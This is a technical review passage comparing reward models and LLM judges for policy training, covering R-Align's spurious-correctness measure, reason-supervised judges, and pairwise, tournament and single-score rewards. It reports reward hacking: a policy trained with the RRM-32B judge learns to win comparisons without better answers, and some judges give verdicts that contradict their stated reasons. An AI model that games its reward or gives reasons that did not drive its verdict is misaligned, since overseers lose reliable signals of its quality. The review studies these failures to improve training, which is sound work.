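The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena. To produce a score, the judge compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, written by another model, STEP3-VL-10B. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. It also got −1 if its answer was more than 60% longer than a short reference or more than 40% longer than a long one.

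The reward rose steadily with both judges. The policies' average score on tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and chat kept rising with Qwen3-14B as the judge but fell sharply with RRM-32B. The policy trained with RRM-32B had therefore learned to win comparisons without writing better answers.

The two judges have equal accuracy but differ in size, base model and training. Qwen3-14B also shares the policy's lineage, which had helped in Malik and colleagues' experiment. The developers of RRM-32B's family report improving a policy with RRM verdicts, but they held tournaments between several answers to a prompt and used the resulting Elo ratings (the system used in chess) as rewards, instead of comparing each answer with a fixed opponent.

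### Right verdicts for unsound reasons

R-Align calls a correct verdict with an unsound reason "spurious correctness". In its example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a short list of tips, and the other gives a clinical account of public speaking anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the first answer, but its reason is that the bulleted list is easy to scan. The reason in the reference explanation is that the answer is kind to the user.

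A stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, grades the reasons. It first picks out the decisive points in a reference explanation, such as a factual error. It then checks whether the judge's explanation names those points, and finally passes or fails the explanation. A vague remark that one answer is "more detailed" fails. If $\hat l_i$ is the judge's verdict on pair $i$, $l_i$ the correct label and $v_i$ is 1 when the explanation passes, the two measures are

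$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i = l_i]}, \qquad \text{F-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat l_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 1]$$

S-Corr is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons are unsound. F-Score is the share of all $N$ pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right, which equals accuracy times (1 − S-Corr). Suppose two judges each get 75 of 100 pairs right, and the grader rejects the explanations for 45 of the first judge's correct verdicts and 30 of the second's. Both judges have an accuracy of 75%, but the first has an S-Corr of 60% and an F-Score of 30%, while the second has an S-Corr of 40% and an F-Score of 45%.

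These made-up numbers are close to the real ones for HelpSteer3:

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, S-Corr | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, S-Corr | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RRM-32B, F-Score | 30.6 | 56.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, F-Score | 44.5 | 70.2 | 41.1 |

A judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly, so some spurious correctness is unavoidable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, contrast this with mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number. On HelpSteer3, they found flawed explanations behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7B judge in the RM-R1 family.

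However, guessing alone doesn't explain RRM-32B's 59% rate on HelpSteer3. A judge that spots the decisive flaw in half of the pairs and guesses on the rest would be right 75% of the time, and only a third of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. RRM-32B may choose by features that often accompany good answers, or its explanations may leave out what decided the verdict.

The base model may also contribute. RRM-32B is built on a DeepSeek-distilled model, and the 32B version of RM-R1 built on such a model has an S-Corr of 50.7% on HelpSteer3. The version built on an ordinary Qwen model has an S-Corr of 32.9%, although its accuracy is 2 points higher.

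### Who decides that a reason is sound

For HelpSteer3, Gemini produced the reference explanations by merging the notes that human annotators had written about each pair. RewardBench 2 and PPE have no such notes, so the researchers told Gemini which answer was labelled better and asked it to explain why. If Gemini found no important difference, it was to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. So on these two benchmarks, the reference explanation is itself a justification written after the verdict, and S-Corr measures disagreement with Gemini.

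Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest S-Corr on PPE of 20 models, at 1.6%, but it picks the labelled answer only 62.7% of the time, less often than Qwen3-14B.

People checked the grader, Gemini, on 53 of Qwen3-14B's explanations for HelpSteer3 pairs. Measured against their judgments, Gemini had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. The check did not cover RRM-32B's explanations or the benchmarks without human notes.

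A model seems to grade explanations more accurately when it compares them with human notes than when it grades them directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 49 explanations they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it graded an explanation directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the explanation with the main points of a human annotator's notes.

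### Training judges on their reasons

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges in two ways, with the same data and settings. The verdict-only judges earned a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, while the R-Align judges earned it only if the explanation also passed. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B graded the explanations, because Gemini would have been too expensive to run throughout training. The researchers then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy as described above. The table shows the judges' results on HelpSteer3 and, in the last column, the policy's average score on eight tests.

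| Judge | Accuracy | S-Corr | F-Score | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no judge training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

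At 14B, verdict-only training raised accuracy by 1.4 points and S-Corr by 6.9. At 8B it changed neither by much on HelpSteer3.

The two trained 8B judges are better matched than RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. They share a base model, data and training settings, and their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks. Yet the policy trained with the R-Align judge scored 2.1 points higher. At 14B, the gap between the policies was 2.3 points, but the R-Align judge was also 3.9 points more accurate on RewardBench 2. At both sizes, the R-Align judge learned from Gemini's explanations as well as from labels, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information rather than the penalty on bad reasons.

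Training improved the policies only in chat. On the three chat tests, the starting policy averaged 47.4 and the best trained policy 69.5. On the other five, which cover mathematics, science, code and precise instructions, every trained policy averaged below the starting policy's 57.8. Scores fell less with the R-Align judges. At 8B, the policy trained with the R-Align judge averaged 55.4 on these five tests, and the one trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 53.7. But that R-Align policy had the lowest score of all on the instruction test, 26.9, compared with 35.0 for the policy whose judge had no special training. The researchers report no margins of error for the policy scores.

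### Seven points behind the correlations

The researchers correlated the policy averages with the judges' accuracy and F-Score to find out what predicts a good policy. The Pearson correlation was between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy and between 0.92 and 0.96 for F-Score, depending on the benchmark.

These correlations are calculated from seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. The researchers don't list the average score for the RRM-32B policy, but the published correlations imply about 54.8, roughly a point above the starting policy and almost 3 points below the next-worst trained policy. Either the collapse left the policy near its starting score, or the score was measured before the policy reached its lowest point.

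RRM-32B has ordinary accuracy, the lowest F-Score and the worst policy. It therefore weakens the correlation for accuracy and strengthens the one for F-Score. Recomputing the correlations from the published tables without it gives:

| Correlation with the policy average | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
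| F-Score, seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| F-Score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

F-Score still predicts better than accuracy on every benchmark, but accuracy now seems to have some predictive value. With only six judges, the 95% confidence interval on HelpSteer3 is about 0.3 to 0.99 for F-Score and about 0 to 0.98 for accuracy, which is too much overlap to tell which predicts better.

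In some pairs of judges, the one with the lower F-Score even produced the higher-scoring policy. The verdict-only 14B judge has a lower F-Score than the untrained 14B model on all three benchmarks, by 4 to 8 points, but its policy scored 0.3 points higher. On RewardBench 2 it also has a lower F-Score than the verdict-only 8B judge (62.5 against 66.1), but its policy scored 1.8 points higher, possibly because the judge is larger.

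### A second test, with human explanations

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, ran a similar comparison at Alibaba's Qwen team, using human-written reasons as the reference. GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 annotators' explanations into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds the character limit". Another model then matched these points one to one with the judge's reasons, so that a single broad remark couldn't count for several points. The best of 19 recent models recovered only about 40% of the human points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered little more than half as many points as o3.

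In training, a judge earns nothing for a wrong verdict. For a correct one, its score depends on which of its reasons match the annotators' points and on the order in which it lists them. Suppose the annotators made four points and the judge lists three reasons. If its first and third reasons match, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If the first and second match, it is $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$. This rewards judges for putting the important reasons first.

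The control judge used the same training pipeline but was rewarded only for its verdict. For a 30B base model, supervising the reasons as well raised the RM-Bench score from 84.9 to 87.1 and the JudgeBench score from 75.7 to 82.0. The team then used each judge to train a policy from the same starting point and tested both policies on the second version of Arena Hard. On creative writing, the score rose from 41.1 to 62.0 with the verdict-only judge and to 69.1 with the judge whose reasons were supervised. On hard prompts, it rose from 12.6 to 19.1 and 21.2, respectively. The margins of error are about 2 points, so the gap between the two policies is clear only on creative writing.

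Verdict-only training also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. With supervised reasons, the share was close to zero.

### Supervising criteria and differences

Two papers from November 2026, which share several authors, supervise the steps of a judgment more closely. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge called STEP-GRM, which writes a list of criteria, decides which answer is better on each one or declares a tie, and then gives a final verdict. During training, a separate 4B model is given one criterion at a time and makes its own decision. The judge earns one reward for a correct verdict and another for agreeing with the 4B model on the criteria. If the judge favours answer A on all four of its criteria and the 4B model chooses A, A, tie and B, the judge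 gets half of the second reward. This discourages the judge from choosing a winner first and then deciding every criterion in that answer's favour. The training also guides the judge towards criteria that a stronger model wrote.

In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the differences between the two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria and decides. It gets zero reward for a wrong verdict. For a correct one, the reward depends on how many of the differences in a reference list it found. The number of listed differences that count is capped at the length of the reference list. Without this cap, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

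Both papers include a verdict-only control, and in both the control's reasons got worse, as they did at 14B in *R-Align* and in the Qwen team's experiment. The measures below all come from HelpSteer3 data, but each study defines its own, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | What it measures, in % | Before reinforcement learning | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
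| *R-Align*, 14B | correct verdicts with sound reasons | 44.5 | 40.1 | 54.0 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | human points recovered | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | criteria that match human ones | 30.2 | 27.4 | 35.3 |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | reference evidence cited | 68.3 | 54.1 | 79.6 |

In the three studies that report accuracy for these judges, it rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points under verdict-only training, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have seen improvement. RIGHTDIFF reports spurious correctness of 22.5% for the verdict-only judge and 4.6% for the full method. These rates are not comparable with RRM-32B's 59% because the reference evidence, grading and selection of pairs differ.

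Both November studies trained policies with DPO on fixed answers. Their starting policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an average win rate of 40.3 over three measures from two chat benchmarks. Training raised the average to 48.8 with the 8B STEP-GRM judge, 48.7 with the 8B RIGHTDIFF judge and 47.1 with a scalar model from Skywork. The 4B judges only matched the scalar model, at 46.9 and 47.1. Neither policy comparison includes the verdict-only control, so the results don't show whether better reasons caused the gains. Unsound reasons should also do less harm under DPO than under PPO, because the answers are fixed.

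### Whether the written reason causes the verdict

In the R-Align experiments, the policy receives a reward of +1 or −1 but not the judge's explanation, so an unsound explanation can harm it only through the verdicts. In the presentation example, if the judge based its choice on the bulleted list, the policy will learn to add lists. If the judge based its choice on the sympathy and added the remark about lists afterwards, the policy will learn to be kind, and the bad explanation does no harm. Removing the bullets and checking whether the verdict changes would distinguish these cases, but *R-Align* grades the text of explanations and does not run this test.

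Several results suggest that a judge's verdicts don't always follow from its reasons. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues left out the reward for individual criteria, the judge's verdicts kept improving, but its decisions on the criteria agreed less and less with the small model's.

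In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older extraction program, with correct source labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. The judges' rankings and explanations changed substantially with the labels, which should not have mattered because the summaries stayed the same. The judges were much steadier when they had to write down evidence for each criterion, with quotations, and could not edit it before scoring.

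Writing out reasons does affect verdicts, though. RRM-32B was compared with a judge trained on the same data and base model to give its verdict directly. On RewardBench, RRM-32B scored higher than the direct judge in the Reasoning category (98.3 against 90.9) but lower in Chat Hard (81.1 against 85.1). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less reliable when told to skip the explanation, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved. These comparisons don't show that the reason a judge gives determined its verdict.

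Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, edited the internal activations of 41 judges. In the typical judge, these edits could change the verdict as early as 58% of the way through the network, but they could read the verdict directly only at about 91%. On a set of items where the more attractive answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time on average. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after removing the influence of length, position and other surface features. So a judge can hold information about quality that its verdict does not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram note that they have not shown which information a judge used. They also read each verdict from the probabilities of the verdict words, so the experiment does not test long written explanations.

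Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to judging explanations against a reference, because a valid reason can differ from the reference and one that resembles it can rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, scores whether an explanation's claims are true and follow from each other, whether they cover the important differences, and whether they are sufficient to support the verdict. When scoring sufficiency, it assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

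Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and each comparison runs from −1 (B much better) to +1 (A much better). The explanation establishes that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy but does not cover clarity. In the worst case the total is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = -0.1$, so B could still be the better answer and the verdict for A lacks full support. If the explanation also establishes a tie on clarity, the worst case is +0.3 and the verdict is fully supported.

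The 8B judge trained with DeCert scored 76.2 on RM-Bench, and a verdict-only judge trained on the same data scored 73.5. The R-Align 8B judge scored 72.8, so its sounder reasons did not bring higher accuracy in this comparison, though it was trained on different data. DeCert checks whether an explanation justifies the verdict, but not whether the explanation led to the verdict. A judge could therefore pass by arguing well for an answer it had picked for its length.

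## Scalar and generative models trained on the same labels, then used for training

In *RRC*, published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preferences, then used each one to train the same policy. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but the policy trained with it was only slightly better. The gap widened when the researchers changed how they converted the generative model's outputs into rewards.

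### The matched pair

The researchers trained a scalar and a generative reward model from each of two base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained all four on the 40,500 HelpSteer3 preferences in a single pass, with the same learning rate and batch size. The scalar models used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and the generative models were thinking judges that compared two answers. The 3B generative model clearly beat the 3B scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

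The researchers fine-tuned the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples, then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 prompts with eight answers each. They first converted the judge's verdicts into scores with a common method. The judge compares each sampled answer with a reference answer, which the policy generates by always picking the most likely next word. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to the letter that labels the sampled answer.

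The table shows the policies that reason before they answer. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the share of 805 comparisons that a policy wins against an older GPT-4, corrected for length. MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
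| Scalar, 3B | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| Generative, 3B, probability as reward | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Scalar, 8B | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative, 8B, probability as reward | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with the generative model leads by 0.9 points at 3B and 2.6 at 8B. A win rate near one third on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the smaller lead could easily be chance. At 8B, training with the scalar model produced the better policy on WildBench, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500. Training with any of the four reward models lowered the policy's general knowledge score. SimPO, a variant of DPO that learns from the preferences without a reward model, scored 31.2 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the policy trained with the 3B scalar model.

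### Why the probability of a verdict is a weak reward

Wang and colleagues blame probability collapse. Once a judge has written that answer B is better and why, the letter B is almost certain to follow. Its probability then mostly reflects how clearly the text leads to that letter, rather than how much better B is.

To measure this, they trained a generative model on HelpSteer3 to judge one answer at a time and recorded the probability of its final label after it wrote out its reasoning. The probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in 11.7%. They did not publish the same measurement for the pairwise judges used to train the policies.

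An invented example shows what GRPO does with such rewards. Suppose answers A, B and C nearly always beat the reference and D nearly always loses to it, while in direct comparisons the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to D.

| Answer | Probability reward | GRPO advantage | Wins against the other three | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | +0.59 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.99 | +0.59 | 2 | +0.45 |
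| C | 0.98 | +0.56 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.02 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

With the probabilities as rewards, the policy learns to avoid D but learns almost nothing about A, B and C. With the win counts, GRPO encourages A three times as strongly as B and discourages C.

The win counts are better only if A, B and C really differ in quality. If they are equally good and the judge picks between them at random, their three comparisons have eight possible outcomes. Six of these produce a strict order, so the counts are still 3, 2, 1 and 0 three times out of four, and GRPO strongly reinforces an answer that won by luck.

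Two of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that collapse is only part of the problem. They tried a judge that names the better answer without reasoning, which should keep its probabilities more graded. Policies trained with it scored 32.4 on AlpacaEval 2 at 3B and 35.1 at 8B, about the same as with a reasoning judge (31.4 and 35.8). The researchers also averaged the probabilities from several judgments of each answer, so that an answer favoured six times out of eight would get about 0.75. The policy trained on these averages scored 30.1 at 3B, below the 32.8 for a majority vote.

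The single reference answer may be the larger limitation. Two answers that both clearly beat it get the same reward, no matter how much they differ or how many times the judge repeats the comparison.

### Counting wins

Wang and colleagues therefore used only the judge's verdicts, not its probabilities. In their first method, the judge compares every pair among the eight sampled answers, with each pair in random order to limit position bias, and an answer earns 0.1 points per win. In a stronger version, the judge compares each pair eight times and the majority verdict decides the winner.

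The judge's verdicts can contradict each other. Suppose it prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each answer has one win, so GRPO gets no signal. The researchers resolve such cycles with the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that overrules the fewest votes. In this example, the order A, B, C overrules 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, while C, A, B overrules 10 and B, C, A overrules 12, so the rule picks A, B, C. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, so in practice they use a shortcut that accepts the most lopsided verdicts first and ignores any later verdict that would close a cycle. Resolving cycles added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 3B and 1.9 at 8B.

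The researchers argue that win counts also reflect how much the answers differ in quality, because a much better answer beats more rivals. After the repair, however, the eight answers always form a strict order, so their rewards are always 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.7. GRPO then always gives the best answer +1.53 and the worst −1.53, however much they differ in quality.

The second method can preserve gaps between answers. Before training starts, a fixed policy writes eight reference answers, or anchors, to each prompt, and each new answer earns 0.1 points for every anchor it beats. If four answers beat 7, 6, 6 and 1 anchors, their advantages are +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71, so the weak answer scores far below the others and the two middling ones tie. Because the anchors stay the same as the policy changes, a policy that learned to beat all of them would get equal rewards for all its answers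 and stop learning, though this did not visibly happen in these short runs. Adding anchors helped up to a point, but with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly.

The table compares the methods. Its hours are for the 8B reward models, and its counts of judge calls are calculated from the number of answers, anchors and votes.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | WildBench, 8B | MMLU-Redux, 8B | Calls per prompt | Training hours |
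|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Probability of the verdict | 31.4 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Wins among samples | 36.4 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 28 | 13.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 64 | 10.6 |
| Wins among samples, eight votes | 37.8 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 224 | 15.2 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 512 | 11.8 |

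Win counts beat both the scalar and probability rewards on every benchmark in the table at both model sizes. They also did better when the researchers used the 3B reward models to train a Qwen2.5-7B policy, which scored 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with the scalar model, 30.9 with the probability, and between 33.2 and 35.8 with win counts.

Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient method, but with eight samples, anchors need fewer judge calls than comparing all the samples with each other only when there are three anchors or fewer. With eight anchors, they need more than twice as many. The anchor runs were still faster, perhaps because the judge can start on an answer as soon as the policy has written it, without waiting for the others. The judge also ran as eight parallel copies while training continued, which is why 512 calls per prompt added so little time.

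### Human reasons and ranked scores

The generative models were also trained on the annotators' written reasons, while the scalar models were trained only on which answer won. Wang and colleagues call the comparison controlled because the labels were the same, but the several sentences of explanation per pair could account for part of the generative models' lead on the ranking benchmarks. Training a verdict-only judge and a scalar model on the labels alone, then testing both on RM-Bench, would settle this.

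The scalar models may also have been undertrained. One pass over 40,500 pairs in batches of 256 gives about 158 updates, and Ahrabian and colleagues found that short runs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss were unreliable.

The more important gap is that Wang and colleagues turned the generative model's verdicts into ranks for the reward but left the scalar model's scores unchanged. The gain could therefore come from the generative model or simply from using ranks. Ranking the scalar scores would have been an easy control, because a scalar model can order eight answers without any extra calls.

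Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) had already tested ranks with scalar models in *GOPO*. They scored eight answers per prompt with a Skywork model, gave the best an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaced the others evenly in between. They trained Qwen3 policies this way and with ordinary GRPO, then had GPT-5 compare the two at the same training step. For the 8B policy, the ranked version won 57% of the comparisons on summarisation and 53% on chat, averaged over all reported steps and sampling settings.

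These margins are about as large as those in *RRC*. In the 8B results, the policy trained by counting wins among samples beat GPT-4 38.7% of the time, and the policy trained with the scalar model beat it 33.2% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first should win about 56% of direct comparisons with the second. Ranks alone might therefore explain much of the difference, although the tasks, policies and evaluators are not the same as in *RRC*.

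Part of the gain from ranks may come from faster training. With eight answers, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under Choi and colleagues' rule and 1 under GRPO, so each update is larger under their rule. The policies trained with ranks reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and at that point they won only 50% to 53% of comparisons with the final GRPO policy. The researchers did not test GRPO with a higher learning rate.

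Extra judge calls, however, do not explain the gain in *RRC*. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as the win-counting methods, its best 3B policy scored 32.8, compared with 36.4 and 35.8 for the two win-counting methods.

### Pairwise and single-answer rewards from one judge

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests comparisons more cleanly by keeping the same judge and changing only the question put to it. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model without special training for judging. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and another model had written three to five criteria for each of the 2,560 training prompts.

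Their own method compares every pair of the eight answers on each criterion separately, which gives a table of win rates with one row per answer and one column per criterion. A criterion gets more weight if the answers' win rates on it vary widely, and less if it mostly repeats another criterion. The method blends these weights with the importance that the writer of the criteria assigned. It then builds a best profile and a worst profile from the highest and lowest values in each column. If $D^+$ and $D^-$ are an answer's distances from the best and the worst profile, its reward is

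$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a love poem, and the policy writes eight. The strongest poem wins between 82% and 93% of its comparisons on each of four criteria. Its distances are 0.013 and 0.232, so it gets a reward of 0.95. The weakest poem gets 0.07.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
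| One score per answer, GRPO | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| Ranks of single-answer scores, as in *GOPO* | 62.6 | 31.5 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 53.5 |
| *MatrixReward* on single-answer scores | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| Win rate over all pairs, as in *RRC* | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| Only the order of those win rates | 83.1 | 40.9 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 61.5 |
| *MatrixReward* on pairwise verdicts | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

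Here, ranks derived from single-answer scores lower the average by 1.2 points, and by 3.4 with a Qwen2.5-7B policy, while comparing pairs raises it by 7 points. This supports the view that a comparative judgment contains something a separate score lacks. The two single-answer methods also differ in how they score, since one uses an overall score and the other adds up scores for each criterion. A judge's scores probably tie more often than a scalar model's, so ranking them may add noise that was absent in Choi and colleagues' runs.

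The best matched pair is *MatrixReward* with and without comparisons, which averages 63.0 with them and 57.9 without. Most of this difference comes from AlpacaEval 2 (13 points) and Arena Hard v2 (4 points), which grade a policy by comparing its answers with another model's. On WildBench and WritingBench, which score answers one at a time, the difference is less than 2 points. The same Qwen model was both the training judge and the final evaluator, so a policy that learned to win its comparisons had an advantage on benchmarks that use them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, came from better answers.

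The score also depends on the formula. When Shen and colleagues replaced the distances with a weighted average of the win rates, it fell to 59.8, below the score for the simpler win rate from *RRC*.

The token budgets were also unequal. Over the whole run, the judge processed 0.58 billion tokens for the *RRC* method and 0.07 billion for single scores. The full *MatrixReward* method needed 2 billion, although a version that asks about all the criteria in one call used 0.52 billion and still averaged 62.2. No one tested the single-answer judge with eight times as many tokens, for example by averaging repeated scores, to roughly match *RRC*.

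### When the lead of comparisons disappears

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy to search the web and write long research reports, again with one judge for all methods. Judging all 28 pairs among eight long reports is slow, so they also tried knockout tournaments, in which a report earns a point for each win, from 0 to 3. They can repeat the tournament several times with the reports reshuffled.

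| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| A score for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best of ten settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The policy scored 32.1 before training, so two epochs with one overall score left it where it started. Comparing all pairs beat every single-answer reward after one epoch, but after two it was level with GDPO. GDPO also scores one report at a time, but it rescales each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up, so that a criterion with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the total. Comparing pairs may therefore have helped mainly by speeding up early training.

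Yang and colleagues emphasise the best tournament setting, which leads the strongest alternative by about 4.5 points. The average setting leads by only about 1 point, and results vary erratically between settings. Three reshuffled brackets gave the best result, 52.3, after the first epoch, then dropped to 47.8. Each result comes from a single training run, so a gap of a few points may be noise. As in *MatrixReward*, the model that judged during training also graded the final policies.

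The first epoch took an average of 11.5 hours with single scores, 88.6 hours with all pairs and 67.8 hours with three tournaments. The difference grows with group size, since 8 answers form 28 pairs and 16 answers form 120. *ArenaRL* (2026) therefore uses all pairs mainly as a standard for checking tournament formats that need fewer comparisons.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a scheme that needs fewer judge calls. It splits the answers into random, separate pairs, has the judge compare each pair in both orders, and drops a pair from training if the two verdicts differ. Eight answers need eight calls, the same number as scoring each answer individually. But each answer is compared with only one other, so a good answer loses if it is paired with an excellent one. The scheme also gives shorter winners a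 larger reward to discourage padding.

### A generative model that scores one answer

By contrast, *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that pairwise judging is the wrong format for GRPO because it takes too much compute. The paper trains a 4-billion-parameter generative model that reads one answer and writes a score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Because the score is part of the text, it is not affected when a verdict's probability collapses.

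The model first writes criteria from the prompt alone, then scores every answer to that prompt against them. A judge that writes criteria while reading each answer may hold two answers to different standards. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-Max, a large general model, which scored 79.8 on RM-Bench when it judged directly, 81.5 when it wrote separate criteria for each answer, and 83.0 when it used one set for all answers to a prompt.

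The training data contained only preferences, so the researchers computed rewards by comparing the model's scores for the preferred answer with its scores for the other answer. Suppose the model scores the preferred answer twice, at 8 and 7, and the other answer twice, at 7.5 and 6. The preferred answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The score of 8 beats both opposing scores and gets a reward of 1, while the 7 beats one of them and gets 0.5. After training, the reward model can score a policy's answer without comparing it with another.

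The researchers then trained a Qwen3-8B policy by GRPO for 250 steps.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | Arena Hard | Arena Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger, 32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| 4B, separate criteria for each answer | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
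| CE-RM, 4B, average of four scores | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The margins of error are 1 to 3 points. Shared criteria beat separate ones in all three tests. Averaging four scores per answer also helped, probably because it separates answers that would otherwise tie. This suggests that the single-answer judges in *MatrixReward* would have done better with more judge calls. Doubling the number of answers helped about as much, using half as many judge calls but requiring the policy to generate twice as much text.

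Hu and colleagues showed that a generative model that scores one answer at a time can train a policy effectively. They did not train a policy with a pairwise judge, so their results leave open whether comparisons would have done better. Their benchmark results include one family of judges, J1, in both formats, and neither format is consistently better. On the checkable prompts of PPE, the 8B version of J1 scored 59.2 when it compared answers and 53.8 when it scored them one at a time. On JudgeBench, it scored 42.0 with comparisons and 57.7 with single scores.

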